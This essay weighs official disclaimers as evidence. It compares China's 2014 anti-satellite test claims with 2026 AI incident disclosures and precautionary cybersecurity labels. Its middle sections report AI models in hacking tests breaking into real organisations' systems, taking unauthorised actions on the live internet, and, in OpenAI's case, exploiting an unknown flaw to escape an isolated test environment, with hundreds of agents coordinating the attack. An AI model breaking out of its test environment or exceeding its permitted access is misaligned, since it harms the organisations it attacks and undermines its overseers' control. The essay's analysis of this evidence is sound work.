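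Weeden noticed that China had mentioned a target missile after the tests of January 2010 and January 2013 but not after this one, so he guessed that there had been no target. Arms Control Today's *China Conducts ASAT Test, U.S. Says* (2014) reports his suggestion that the launch might have been a second test of the new high-altitude weapon, which would explain why the Americans were so sure. But Secure World Foundation's 2024 fact sheet lists the launch as an SC-19, probably aimed at a ballistic missile.

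If the fact sheet is right, both governments may have been telling part of the truth, China about the exercise and the United States about what the missile was designed for. CNAS's *China Advances on Missile Defense, With Eye on Dissuading Rivals* (2014) argued at the time that the recent tests had two main purposes: learning to overcome other countries' missile defences and developing anti-satellite systems.

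China's description should change our minds very little, since a government that wanted to test an anti-satellite weapon without another international outcry would also have called the test missile defence. The American accusation should change them somewhat more, because the United States didn't make it routinely. It had not officially called the tests of 2010 and January 2013 anti-satellite tests. The Space Review points out that the United States also had a reason to keep quiet, because accusing China could invite criticism of America's own interceptors. Still, American officials did not explain their "high confidence", and the United States had an interest in criticising a rival.

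An official disclaimer should hardly change our view of whether China can hit satellites in low orbits. The SC-19 hit one in 2007, and calling a later test missile defence doesn't change that. The same applies to the United States, which hit a satellite in 2008, whatever its purpose. The label matters more for high orbits, because China has never publicly hit anything there and outsiders need to know whether it is testing a weapon that could. Secure World Foundation considers China's ability probably mature against low satellites and probably still experimental against high ones.

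### What a misconfigured test explains

AI companies issue disclaimers too, usually about more than a choice of label. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that a "configuration error" had given the models access to the open internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the error was in a test environment run by another company, and that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards.

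According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was working on a different exercise, and all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet. Their mistaken assumption may also explain why they attacked, since the exercises had asked them to hack something. If so, the incidents are weaker evidence of what Claude would do when it knew that its target was real. But an internet connection doesn't by itself let anyone into an organisation's systems. The models still had to break in, and the misconfiguration doesn't explain how they managed it.

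In one respect, the incidents are better evidence than a test on a simulated network, because nobody had built the organisations' systems for a model to attack. They don't show how often the models would succeed, or how well they would do against a strong defence. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A success rate should count only the runs in which a model could reach a real system and tried to get in, rather than all 141,000, because a model without internet access had no chance to break into one.

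On 4 August the UK's AISI reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. A configuration error therefore can't explain in general why models go beyond their permission in such tests, although it could still explain how Anthropic's models got online.

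In OpenAI's July incident, by contrast, agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their escape was itself evidence of hacking ability. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack is therefore unlikely to have been a freak action by one agent, but the agents were exchanging messages, so we can't count them as 700 independent successes.

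Anthropic's disclosure is credible on the main point because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing break-ins by its own product. Its explanation is weaker evidence, since blaming a setting makes a company look better whatever its models can do. An outside investigator could check the setting, though, and the company that ran the test environment can correct it, which should make the same accident less likely. That fix won't protect anyone from a person who obtains a similar model without safeguards and deliberately connects it to the internet.

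### When a company assumes the worst

Companies sometimes treat a model as more capable than they have shown it to be. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, without proof that it had reached that level. OpenAI applies stricter protections at higher levels, so waiting for proof could mean releasing a dangerous model with too little protection.

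A precautionary label is weak evidence that a model has the capability, because a careful company will also label some models that lack it. Suppose the company labels 95% of the models that have the capability and 40% of those that don't. Starting from even odds, a label raises the probability that the model has the capability to about 70%, while the absence of a label lowers it to about 8%. Under a cautious labelling policy, a missing label is therefore stronger evidence than a label, provided that the company applies the policy consistently and tests thoroughly enough for the capability.

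On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High. Taken literally, the phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 90%. It might also be good advertising, since it makes a product sound powerful. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. The pause held up OpenAI's own work, so it is better evidence that the company took the possibility seriously than the phrase is.

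On 1 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. By the company's own standard, the warning had been justified, but OpenAI made both judgements, so the second is not an independent check on the first. AISI's later tests on a hardened network provide some outside support, but they don't settle whether Astra deserved the Critical label, because several test conditions favoured the model.

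One case also can't show how often a capability that a company "cannot rule out" is later confirmed. Outsiders could start to estimate this rate if companies published every precautionary label they applied, along with what later testing found.
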